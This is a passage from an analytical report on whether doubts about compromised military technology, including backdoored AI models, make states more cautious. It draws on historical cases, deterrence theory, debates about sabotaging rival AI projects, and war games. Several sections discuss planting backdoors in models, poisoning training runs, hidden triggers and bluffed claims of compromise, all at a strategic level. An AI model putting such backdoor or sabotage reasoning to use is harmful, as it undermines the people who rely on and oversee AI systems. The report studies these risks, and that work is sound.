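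Most of them kept buying the F-35, including Denmark, even though President Trump was openly demanding Greenland, a Danish territory. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35 and called American weapons a security risk. That October the government decided to add 16 F-35s to the 27 it had already bought. Belgium chose to add 11 to its order for 34, and Britain announced that it would buy 12 of a version that can carry American nuclear bombs. Germany kept its order for 35, which it needs for the same nuclear role.

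The buyers who pulled back had other reasons as well. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability when he cast doubt on the F-35 in March 2025, but Portugal had not ordered any. Spain, which had promised to spend most of its additional defence money in Europe, ruled out the F-35 that August in favour of European aircraft. Switzerland decided in December 2025 to take fewer than the 36 it had planned because the price had risen.

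Canada has hesitated longest. It agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35s, but Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review in March 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States. According to Buckby's *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026), the government had committed to only 16 and had set no deadline for deciding on the rest. The Canadian Press reported in *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026) that the Canadian air force received its first two in October 2026, with the total still undecided. A later Canadian Press story reported that the defence minister confirmed on 29 October that the review was continuing.

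Fear of American control is only one possible reason for the delay. Canada's auditor general found in 2025 that the estimated cost had risen from 19 billion to 27.7 billion Canadian dollars, and the Swedish company Saab is offering to service engines in Canada if Ottawa buys its Gripen fighter. Charron (2026), in *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens*, reports from industry sources that the government was considering a mix of the two, possibly with more than 88 jets. A mixed fleet would be a sensible hedge against losing American support, but Canada would still depend on the United States because the current Gripen has an American engine.

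### Doctored technology in the Soviet Union

In 1981 a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, began giving French intelligence documents about the Soviet effort to obtain Western technology, and France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House, wrote in a CIA journal in 1996 that American officials used Vetrov's lists to supply the Soviet Union with doctored goods. He mentioned flawed computer chips in military equipment and faulty turbines on a gas pipeline.

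Historians generally accept that Vetrov passed on the documents. The sabotage is less certain, because the public accounts come mainly from Americans who were involved. The most dramatic, a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, another former White House official, describes a vast explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982 and attributes it to sabotaged control software. A retired KGB officer from the region replied that the only such accident that year was a small one caused by poor construction. Thomas Rid, a historian of cyber conflict, has also noted that Reed's story lacks independent evidence.

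There is even less evidence about how the Soviet Union reacted. According to Reed, the Americans wanted the Soviets to discover some of the sabotage so that they would suspect everything else they had acquired, and this happened. But no Soviet order to remove or stop acquiring Western equipment has been found, and a US government report in 1985 still described the collection effort as massive. Soviet factories kept copying American computers into the late 1980s. Soviet computing had relied on Western designs since the late 1960s, when the government decided to imitate IBM's machines, so abandoning them would have meant starting again. If Soviet leaders suspected widespread sabotage, they seem to have accepted the risk.

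### Hezbollah's pagers

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran, did act on its fears, and doing so made an attack possible. After it began exchanging fire with Israel in October 2023, Israeli strikes killed many of its commanders. In February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, blamed mobile phones and told members to bury them or lock them in an iron box. In July, Reuters reported that Hezbollah had banned phones from the battlefield and was relying more on pagers, couriers and a private landline network. The switch was reasonable, because a phone regularly reveals its location to the network, while a simple pager only receives messages.

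Israeli intelligence used front companies to sell Hezbollah about 5,000 pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries. It detonated them by sending a message on 17 September 2024, and detonated rigged walkie-talkies the next day. The two attacks killed around 40 people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000.

According to Reuters, Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm, and was still handing out new ones hours before the attack. The *Washington Post* reported that Israel had been supplying the rigged walkie-talkies since 2015 and for nine years had used them only to eavesdrop. That wait is consistent with an attacker saving a hidden weapon for a day when the stakes are high. Israel may also have feared losing the chance to attack, since journalists reported that some Hezbollah members had become suspicious of the pagers.

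Hezbollah's fear of phones led it to use pagers, which were easier for an enemy to booby-trap. Its members could buy phones in any shop, in many models, so an enemy would have found it hard to put bombs in most of them. The pagers came in a bulk order from a supplier with few other customers. A state could take a similar risk if it rejected commercial AI models and had one small, trusted company build its own, because an enemy would know which company to infiltrate.

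After the explosions, Hezbollah gave up the devices and relied more on couriers, landlines and meetings in person. On 20 September an Israeli strike killed Ibrahim Aqil and other senior commanders meeting beneath a building in Beirut, and a week later another strike killed Nasrallah. The commanders in Beirut may have met in person because they no longer trusted their equipment, but commanders meet for many reasons, and Israel had other sources inside Hezbollah.

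Iran reacted as well. Reuters reported on 23 September, citing two Iranian security officials, that the Revolutionary Guards had told all their members to stop using any communication device and had started inspecting their equipment. In October Iran banned pagers and walkie-talkies from passenger flights. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the authorities told officials and their bodyguards not to use devices connected to public networks. The *New York Times* later reported that Israel had found several Iranian leaders, who were careful with their own phones, by tracking the phones of less careful bodyguards.

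### What the cases have in common

The table combines these cases with the earlier ones. A weakness counts as specific if the user knew what the flaw was, and as general if the user only suspected that something was wrong.

| Case | Weakness | Suspect a rival? | Substitute? | War on? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma, Germany | General | Yes | No | Yes | Kept, with new procedures |
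| Crypto AG, Iran | General | Yes, behind a Swiss company | Poor | No | Kept buying |
| US weapons that failed cyber tests | Specific | No known attacker | No | No major war | Kept buying, repaired some |
| Centrifuges after Stuxnet, Iran | Specific | Yes | No | No | Kept, with more monitoring |
| Musudan missile, North Korea | General | Yes | Yes, another engine | No | Dropped, for unknown reasons |
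| Old hardware in US nuclear command | General | Yes | Yes, but slow to arrive | No | Kept in isolation, modernised late |
| DJI drones, US Army | Mostly general | Yes | Partial | No major war | Stopped, with exceptions |
| DJI drones, Ukraine | Specific | A friend of the enemy | Poor | Yes | Kept, now slowly replacing |
| F-35 alloy, United States | Specific but harmless | Yes | Yes, within weeks | No | Paused for a month |
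| Control of the F-35, foreign buyers | General | No, an ally | Yes, but costly | No | Most kept buying, Canada undecided |
| Doctored technology, Soviet Union | General | Yes | Poor | No | Probably kept (disputed) |
| Mobile phones, Hezbollah | Specific | Yes | Yes, pagers | Yes | Replaced at the front |
| Pagers, Hezbollah | Specific | Yes | Poor | Yes | Abandoned after the attack |

The outcomes most closely match whether the user had a good substitute. In all six cases before the pager attack where the substitute was poor or missing, the user kept the suspect equipment, although the Soviet case is uncertain. Users generally switched when a replacement was cheap and quick. Hezbollah was the exception, giving up its pagers even though its only alternatives were slower, but by then it had proof of tampering.

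The other columns explain less. Germany and Ukraine kept suspect equipment during a war, while Hezbollah changed its equipment twice during one. Those who knew the exact flaw often repaired it, as happened after Stuxnet, whereas the US Army's vaguer distrust of DJI led to a ban. The suspect was a rival or a rival's friend in nearly every case, so the table can't show how much the suspect's identity matters.

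Thirteen rows are weak support for any pattern, especially since several describe the same product or organisation. The "Substitute" entries are also judgments made after the outcome was known. The US military had found nothing to match DJI's drones for the price, so "poor" would be a defensible entry there too, and would add another exception. The Army could go without because it needed small drones less than Ukraine did. The pattern may be about how much the user would lose at that moment by stopping, as the earlier calculation would predict.

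Users in these cases also seldom gave up the task that the suspect equipment performed. The US Army went on flying other drones, and Canada is choosing between two fighters. This suggests that a government with doubts about one AI model would first look for another supplier. People took back a machine's work only in limited roles, as couriers for Hezbollah and as observers watching Iran's centrifuges. That work was simple enough for people to take over at short notice, which may not be true of the work at a headquarters that has relied on AI for years.

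## Does deterrence theory say that shared vulnerability keeps the peace?

In the cases so far, a user doubted its own equipment, and it made no difference whether its rival had similar doubts. The restraint argument works only if rivals hold back together. Nuclear strategy offers the best-known example of rivals restrained by a shared weakness. For most of the Cold War, neither superpower could protect its cities from the other's missiles, and many strategists thought this was why neither attacked. If two armies both knew that their AI systems might be compromised, perhaps each would be as careful as the superpowers were.

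### The nuclear argument

The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars rather than win them. A government would not attack if it expected atomic bombs in return, so a country's first task was to make sure it could retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that owning bombs did not guarantee the ability to retaliate. The bombers or missiles had to survive the first attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets. An enemy that could reliably prevent any one of these steps would not need to fear retaliation.

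Thomas Schelling concluded that each side should want the other's weapons to be safe from attack. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, which gives its rival a reason to fire earlier still. Weapons that can destroy cities but not the enemy's weapons, such as the submarine missiles of the time, give nobody a reason to strike first. Robert Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that once each side could devastate the other after absorbing an attack, extra warheads brought very little advantage.

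The United States and the Soviet Union wrote part of this reasoning into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each promised not to defend its whole territory against missiles, and could keep only two small sites with 100 interceptors apiece, which they cut to one site in 1974. Both governments agreed to leave most of their people exposed because they thought a side with a good defence might be tempted to strike first. Each also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

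Nobody can say how much mutual vulnerability contributed to the peace, because there was only one Cold War. It also included some very close calls. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. Horowitz recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a malfunction and told his superiors so. Ford (2026) describes a long-running split among American strategists over how reliable deterrence is. Keith Payne, a critic of the "easy deterrence" school, places Brodie, Schelling and Jervis in it. That school holds that stable deterrence is fairly simple to achieve and largely predictable.

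Even on the optimists' account, vulnerability keeps the peace only if both sides know about it and neither can use it to disarm the other. It must also be roughly equal, meaning that each side can do the other unacceptable damage, even if their arsenals differ in size.

### How hidden compromise differs

Both sides may know in general that AI systems can be compromised, but only the attacker knows that a particular system has been. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that during the Cold War, Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their bases. Washington could therefore count the weapons it faced. A general who relies on a backdoored targeting model has no similar evidence of the threat, and so may feel safe.

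Exposure to tampering is also unlikely to be equal. Gartzke and Lindsay thought in 2016 that only the United States, Russia, Israel and Britain were in the top tier of states able to run sophisticated, persistent and secret penetrations. That list is probably out of date, but some states are still much better at this than others. Potential losses differ too, because one backdoor can do far more damage to an army that has delegated a great deal than to one that still runs on human orders and paper maps. Holding back would therefore look more urgent to one side than to the other.

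The comparison is weakest on the condition about disarming. A backdoor that makes weapons fail is, in Schelling's terms, the dangerous kind of weapon, because it attacks the other side's ability to fight back. Breaking into nuclear command software would attack the step in Wohlstetter's list where the force receives its orders. Compromising a fleet of reconnaissance drones is less serious, since a nuclear state that lost all its drones could still retaliate against cities. How destabilising a compromise is therefore depends on what the state has delegated. Tampering would threaten the nuclear peace most in nuclear command, where almost nobody yet proposes to let AI make decisions.

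Nuclear vulnerability was also hard to escape. A state could not make its cities safe with a few months of extra work, and the 1972 treaty discouraged it from trying. Any army that suspects a backdoor, however, will look for it, replace the model or take it offline, and nobody would think this aggressive. A true counterpart to the treaty would require governments to leave their military software open to tampering and to let rivals confirm that it was.

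### Reveal the exploit or hide it

Gartzke and Lindsay's main argument starts from a difference between nuclear weapons and cyber attacks. A state can frighten its enemies by showing off its missiles, because knowing about a missile does little to help an enemy stop it. But if a state reveals a cyber exploit, the enemy can repair the flaw. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and software companies patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker could hint at an exploit without giving details, but a bluffing government could say the same thing, so exploits are nearly useless for preventing a war even though they are useful for winning one.

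Secret compromise is dangerous because it leads the two sides to judge their chances of winning differently. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, and each thinks it has an even chance of winning, so each expects a net gain of 30 from war. Any division that gives both at least 30 leaves them at least as well off as war would. If one state secretly breaks into the other's command software and raises its chance of winning to 95%, it expects 75 from war and will not settle for less. Its opponent, unaware of the break-in, still insists on at least 30. Those demands add up to 105, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

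If the victim knew its software was compromised, it would expect to lose 15 by fighting and would settle for very little. But the attacker cannot reveal this, because the victim would then fix the software and go back to demanding 30. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

They then work out what would happen in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether someone has really compromised a command system and what its owner has noticed.

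| What the owner notices | System is clean | System is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is more likely |
| A compromise it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the owner may strike early | The rival can coerce, or the owner may strike early |
| A compromise it repairs, or thinks it has | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

A state that fears losing the use of its weapons might strike early. Gartzke and Lindsay think the worst case is a compromise that goes undetected, which they consider most likely between a strong state and a weak one. For example, the United States would probably penetrate North Korea's command system in case deterrence failed. North Korea might then go to the brink of war because it wrongly believed its missiles still worked.

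For AI systems, the middle row of the table matters more than it did in 2016. Gartzke and Lindsay mostly assume that a target that discovers an exploit can disable it, though they allow for exceptions such as implants in hardware that is hard to reach. A backdoor in a model can be another exception, because it is so hard to remove. Since detectors also raise false alarms, a government in a crisis could easily believe, rightly or wrongly, that it has a compromise it cannot repair. A state that has kept its staff officers is safer in that situation than one that has let them go, because it can switch the model off and have people do the work. It would act more slowly, but it would not have to choose between striking early and giving in.

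### Capability, dependence and networks

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider described a related problem in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019). Digital networks make armed forces much more effective, but the more the forces gain from the networks, the more they depend on them. In a crisis, this gives both sides more reason to strike first, the enemy to attack the networks and the dependent state to use its forces before it loses control of them.

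Delegating to AI would deepen this sort of dependence. An army whose software plans a campaign in minutes may be far stronger than its neighbour while the software works, but nearly helpless if it fails. If both neighbours delegate, they share a vulnerability that gives an advantage to whoever attacks first, whereas shared nuclear vulnerability was supposed to discourage attacking first.

How bad this gets depends on how a state builds its systems, the subject of Schneider's 2026 article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. She treats nuclear forces as networks of nodes (such as satellites, command posts and bombers) and the links between them. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but it can fail all at once if an attacker gets into a hub. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them loses its abilities gradually, but it costs more and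 is harder to control tightly. Political leaders keep the number of nuclear command posts small because they want very few people to be able to order a launch.

Schneider also asks whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network. If they do, an attack meant for a conventional war may damage nuclear warning by mistake. She expects the following risks:

| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
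|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional forces share the network | Escalation that nobody planned | Accidental nuclear use |
| They have separate networks | A deliberate first strike | Most resilient, but slow and expensive |

An attacker is most tempted to strike deliberately when it can be sure what it will hit and that the damage will last. Complexity takes away that confidence, but it also makes accidents harder to foresee.

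American early warning used to depend on a few scarce satellites. It now draws on many sensors, and software can compare their readings and discard any that don't fit, so corrupting one sensor achieves little. But the data from all of them flow into a small number of processing centres. Schneider considers false or altered data there more dangerous than an attack that shuts a centre down. Shutting one down requires access that is very hard to get, and the effect may not last because most centres should have backups. Altered data can make operators lose trust in everything they see, and the less they understand the algorithms, the smaller the alteration needed to do this.

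An AI model that processes data from every sensor, or that is installed across many types of weapon, is a hub of this kind even if it runs on computers in a hundred places, because any backdoor would be in every copy. Schneider discusses a similar case, where a state has secret, lasting access to a flawed component, such as a chip, inside many of a rival's nuclear weapons. She thinks that state might risk a first strike, although getting into the supply chain would take years and rarely succeed. Buying separately built models would spread this risk, as it would for drones, but the models might give conflicting answers when commanders are in a hurry, and commanders would then lose some of the speed that made delegation attractive.

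### When uncertainty makes states careful

The trouble so far has come from victims who suspect nothing, but Gartzke and Lindsay concede that a state that fears its deterrent is incomplete may behave more carefully. In the earlier example, if the victim had put the chance of a compromise at 20%, it would have expected only 21 from fighting. The two demands would then have added up to 96, and a deal would have been possible. Any estimate above about 11% would have made a deal possible.

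Suspicion helps even more when neither side has been compromised. If both states see a 20% chance that their own weapons are compromised, each will settle for 21, which leaves 58 to bargain over instead of the previous 40. This is the strongest argument that shared vulnerability keeps the peace, because two governments that doubt their own weapons are both more willing to settle.

But if each state has secretly broken into the other's systems, each expects to win and demands 75, so their shared vulnerability makes agreement impossible. Even if each allows a 20% chance that the other has done the same to it, which would make the odds even again, each still demands 66. They can reach a deal only if each thinks it more likely than not (about 56%) that its own systems have been penetrated. That much suspicion is a lot to expect, because a government has detailed reports on its own successful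 operations and can only guess at the enemy's. In war games that Schneider helped to run, players who held cyber exploits tended towards overconfidence.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a different case for caution in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI may help the side that hides and deceives at least as much as the side that searches, whereas many analysts fear that AI will find every hidden missile and so make a disarming first strike possible. An attacker that cannot trust its sensors and algorithms cannot be sure of destroying every missile, and a few surviving warheads would be enough to punish it.

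For hidden compromise, this means the attacker has doubts as well. Someone who planted a backdoor two years ago may not know whether the owner has since replaced the model or whether the trigger still works on the current version, and testing the trigger could reveal the backdoor. Even an attacker who is 90% confident that the backdoor would stop nuclear retaliation faces a one-in-ten chance of losing its cities. Few governments would accept that risk in peacetime. An attacker who needs only to win a skirmish would accept much worse odds, so this caution protects nuclear forces better than it protects drones.

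Horowitz lists other reasons to expect caution: armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly, and like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. In the United States, the difficulty of fully validating systems that contain AI is already a key obstacle to adopting them. But he recognises that caution can also be risky. A good algorithm could spot a launch sooner and give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. A government that refuses to use one because it distrusts AI may have to decide faster, with worse information.

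Schneider observes that uncertainty about one's own vulnerabilities can make people either complacent or anxious. She argues that both reactions reduce the pressure to escalate deliberately but leave people unprepared for the effects of an attack. An anxious government may also put its forces on alert or delegate launch authority to commanders, which makes accidents more likely.

### Confidence in a second strike

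Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second strike to be less tempted by risky nuclear automation, such as automated warning systems with too few people monitoring them, or nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

Some facts fit this argument. The United States has submarines that nobody can reliably find, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of nuclear command. In 2016, when the Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, Robin Rand, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles, said that the plan was to keep a crew aboard and that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Russia, by contrast, has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Russian sources have talked of uncrewed nuclear bombers.

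Russia is an awkward example, though, because it also has a large and varied arsenal that could survive an attack. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces, which might lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but adding a second cause makes the theory harder to disprove. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, and says the link with second-strike confidence will be tested in the coming years.

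If he is right, fear of hidden compromise does least to restrain the states whose mistakes in a crisis would be most worrying. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a secure state would delegate a nuclear launch decision to AI only if the chance of compromise were below 0.01%, while a state afraid of losing its arsenal would accept a chance of up to about 1%. If both put the chance at 0.5%, the secure state would refuse to delegate and the insecure state would go ahead.

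Doubts about the AI system make delegation less attractive, but doubts about the existing command network make it more attractive, because a leader who thinks an enemy could block a launch order is less confident of being able to retaliate. By Horowitz's logic, that leader should be more tempted by automation, of which the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", is the usual example. A rival that spreads doubt about the network to make the leader cautious may instead prompt the leader to automate more of the arsenal.

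Better surveillance could have the same effect. Drones and algorithms might one day track mobile missile launchers and submarines closely enough to threaten them. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon, because a launcher can move after a sensor finds it and before a missile arrives, and watching for submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. But surveillance could have this effect even if weaker nuclear states only believed that such tracking was happening.

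He suggests that governments could at least agree to keep people in control of launch decisions, and could tell one another about autonomous systems they have deployed, on the model of a 1972 American–Soviet agreement on naval incidents. The states least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack would have the least reason to sign such an agreement.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence specific to AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, because whoever built it first might dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after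 the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. They present it as a description of incentives that states already have, and suggest ways to make it more stable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default. It says sabotage could begin quietly, with cyber attacks and the poisoning of models, and in extreme cases escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it. Those requirements resemble the knowledge and rough equality that nuclear deterrence requires.

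Critics doubt that states can meet these conditions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, compares the proposal with a standard checklist for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It considers the biggest problem to be the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. But AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no moment when a rival has clearly crossed the line, and a foreign government would have to notice from outside. Under the proposal, states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

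MIRI also argues that sabotage would only cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. A state that believes the prize is world domination may put up with delays. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and that could lead to ordinary war.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments could misjudge each other's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that relied partly on better algorithms. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a secret project and attack it. If each side expects the other to make such mistakes, each has a reason to attack first. Wildeford, in *Mutual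 sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also objects that mutual assured destruction depends on a clear red line. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could stabilise the situation. A vague red line can also deter to some extent. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Nobody has announced exactly what would get an aircraft shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its aircraft would never be shot down.

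Delaney splits the argument into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone got superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show how an argument can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

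Researchers at RAND have proposed almost the reverse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Both sides can appeal to the Cold War, when the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected the missiles that would retaliate. MAIM would leave AI projects exposed like the cities, while the RAND proposals treat them more like the missiles. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even advise against the strongest cyber security, so that rivals can see into AI projects and have an alternative to bombing them.

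### Sabotaging a project and spoiling trust in a system

MAIM is meant to stop or slow AI that a rival is still building. Fear of hidden compromise concerns a system that already exists, and it restrains the owner only if the owner becomes unwilling to use the system. A state could wreck a rival's training run without giving the rival any reason to doubt the targeting model it built last year. It could also fail to delay a new model but still lead the rival's army to distrust it.

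The methods also differ, because sabotage meant to delay a project has to do visible damage, while a backdoor is meant to go unnoticed. That visibility is why MIRI expects developers to notice sabotage and recover from it.

Under deterrence, a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's project also promises to leave it alone if the work stops, and the threat is pointless unless the rival believes that promise. An army that distrusts its own software has received no such promise. Holding back doesn't remove any backdoor, and nobody rewards the army for it, so its restraint lasts only as long as its doubts.

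A rival could still try to create those doubts on purpose. Delaney suggests that China might insert backdoors into American training runs, "or claim that they have done so", and that this could stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive work. Claiming to have inserted a backdoor seems to avoid Gartzke and Lindsay's dilemma, because the claim gives the owner nothing to help repair the model, and inspectors cannot prove it false.

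But a rival with a working backdoor usually wants to keep it secret for use in a war, so a careful owner would doubt a rival that claims to have one. Suppose a rival would announce a real backdoor 10% of the time, and would falsely claim one 40% of the time if it had none. An army that had put the chance of a compromise at 1.2% should then lower its estimate to about 0.3% on hearing the claim. With the earlier figures for theatre command, the army could then use a system it should otherwise reject.

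To be believed, the rival would have to give something up, such as by revealing one real backdoor. The owner would repair or discard that model, but it would also know that the rival can get past its inspectors, and it might reasonably doubt every other model from the same supplier. According to Thomas Reed's disputed account, American officials hoped to create this kind of doubt when they let the Soviet Union discover some of the doctored technology. The method suits a state that would rather deter its enemy from using AI than exploit that AI in a war, and it works only once or twice before the owner changes suppliers or improves its checks.

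## What do war games and surveys show about leaders who doubt their systems?

Leaders who doubt their own systems might become more cautious, or they might take new risks to make up for the weakness. Real nuclear crises are too rare and too secret to show which is more likely, so researchers have invented crises and recorded how people responded. Other researchers have tested how much soldiers trust advice from AI.

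### A crisis with a compromised command network

The fullest evidence comes from a war game that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories (an American nuclear weapons laboratory), Harvard, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had expertise in nuclear weapons. Some were students.

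Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State, with members taking roles such as head of state and defence minister. Our State and its neighbour, Other State, are equally strong, and both have nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares that it now rules the region and will defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, but nobody played Other State, so they never saw how it would respond. Of the 115 teams, 97 played both crises.

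Only the information about hacking differed between teams. The organisers gave each team two sheets, chosen at random. One said either that Our State had an exploit that could break into the enemy's nuclear command network, or that it had no such access. The other said either that intelligence had found that the enemy could break into Our State's network, or that the network had no weakness. Either attack was highly likely to succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams told of a weakness also read that it was unclear how to fix it.

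In the first crisis, 33% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, 16% launched a cyber attack on the enemy's nuclear command network, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second crisis, these figures rose to 81%, 69% and 9%. The results depended heavily on which sheets a team had received:

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear alert, second crisis | Used its exploit, first crisis | Used its exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
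|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | Nearly 90% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | Nearly 90% | About 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Lowest of the four | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | In between | Had none | Had none | 0% |

Teams that feared losing control of their nuclear weapons did not rush to use them. No team's plan gave cyber weakness as a reason for a nuclear attack, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that fear of it created no immediate incentive to pre-empt. The teams that could attack the enemy's network were more aggressive. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote of trying to disable or destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned to do so with a cyber attack on nuclear command.

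Among players with only the weakness, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One cited doubts about whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". This supports the theory that a state unsure of its own weapons will be more willing to settle.

These teams' actions are weaker evidence than their statements. Teams with neither the exploit nor the weakness also used no nuclear weapons, so the weakness could not have lowered the rate further. In the first crisis, the two groups went on alert equally often. Some of the restraint may also have been resignation, since one player said the team had not expected to be able to launch. The evidence is also limited because only nine teams used nuclear weapons, and the gap between 21% and 11% is a difference of two or three teams.

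The two sheets described the exploit and the weakness in almost the same words, but players had much more faith in the exploit. Just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans for the second crisis anyway. Many teams with the weakness planned to repair it, for example by patching software, although the sheet gave them no way to do so. This counts against the premise that leaders believe their systems may be compromised, because many players assumed they could deal with a serious weakness even with an intelligence report describing it. Real warnings are usually much vaguer, like the scattered hints about Enigma, and so even easier to discount.

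None of the players would have to live with the results, and few had ever advised a head of state. In the second crisis, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 without one. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that experts would be more careful. The game did hold people's attention better than a questionnaire. In an online version, 97.5% of players answered correctly when asked about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who read the same material in a survey.

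### Dead hands and analogue back-ups

Some teams responded to the weakness in their networks by delegating more. Schneider and colleagues write that "many" planned to give launch authority to lower commanders or to automate it. They base this on the teams' written plans but don't give a count, so the rate can't be compared with that of teams whose networks were sound.

One team that had only the weakness planned to stress its "dead hand orders" so that the enemy would expect retaliation even after a successful first strike. Another wanted to protect its command network by disabling it and leaving the nuclear forces to operate autonomously. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

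A team with both the weakness and the exploit responded most drastically, during the first crisis and before any invasion. It separated part of its nuclear force from the command network and authorised lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the network. It also planned to tell the enemy it had done so. An intrusion into a computer system could then have started a nuclear war without a cabinet decision.

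At least one player favoured older technology, writing that the weakness encouraged both "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command" and a move to analogue equipment. These two responses would have opposite effects on the use of AI, but the player saw both as ways to rely less on a network that the enemy could enter.

Players who knew about a compromise handed over more authority, which seems to contradict the restraint argument. But the compromise was in the network that connects leaders to their weapons, and players saw automation as the cure. Nothing on the sheets suggested that the enemy could also hack an automated launch system. The attack also affected only availability, since it would have blocked launch orders without altering them. So the teams doubted only the existing network, which makes automation more attractive, and never had to decide whether to trust a machine that might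 launch on an enemy's signal.

### How far soldiers trust an AI adviser

Delegation also depends on the officers who use a system, since they may ignore a machine they distrust or defer to one they should question. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

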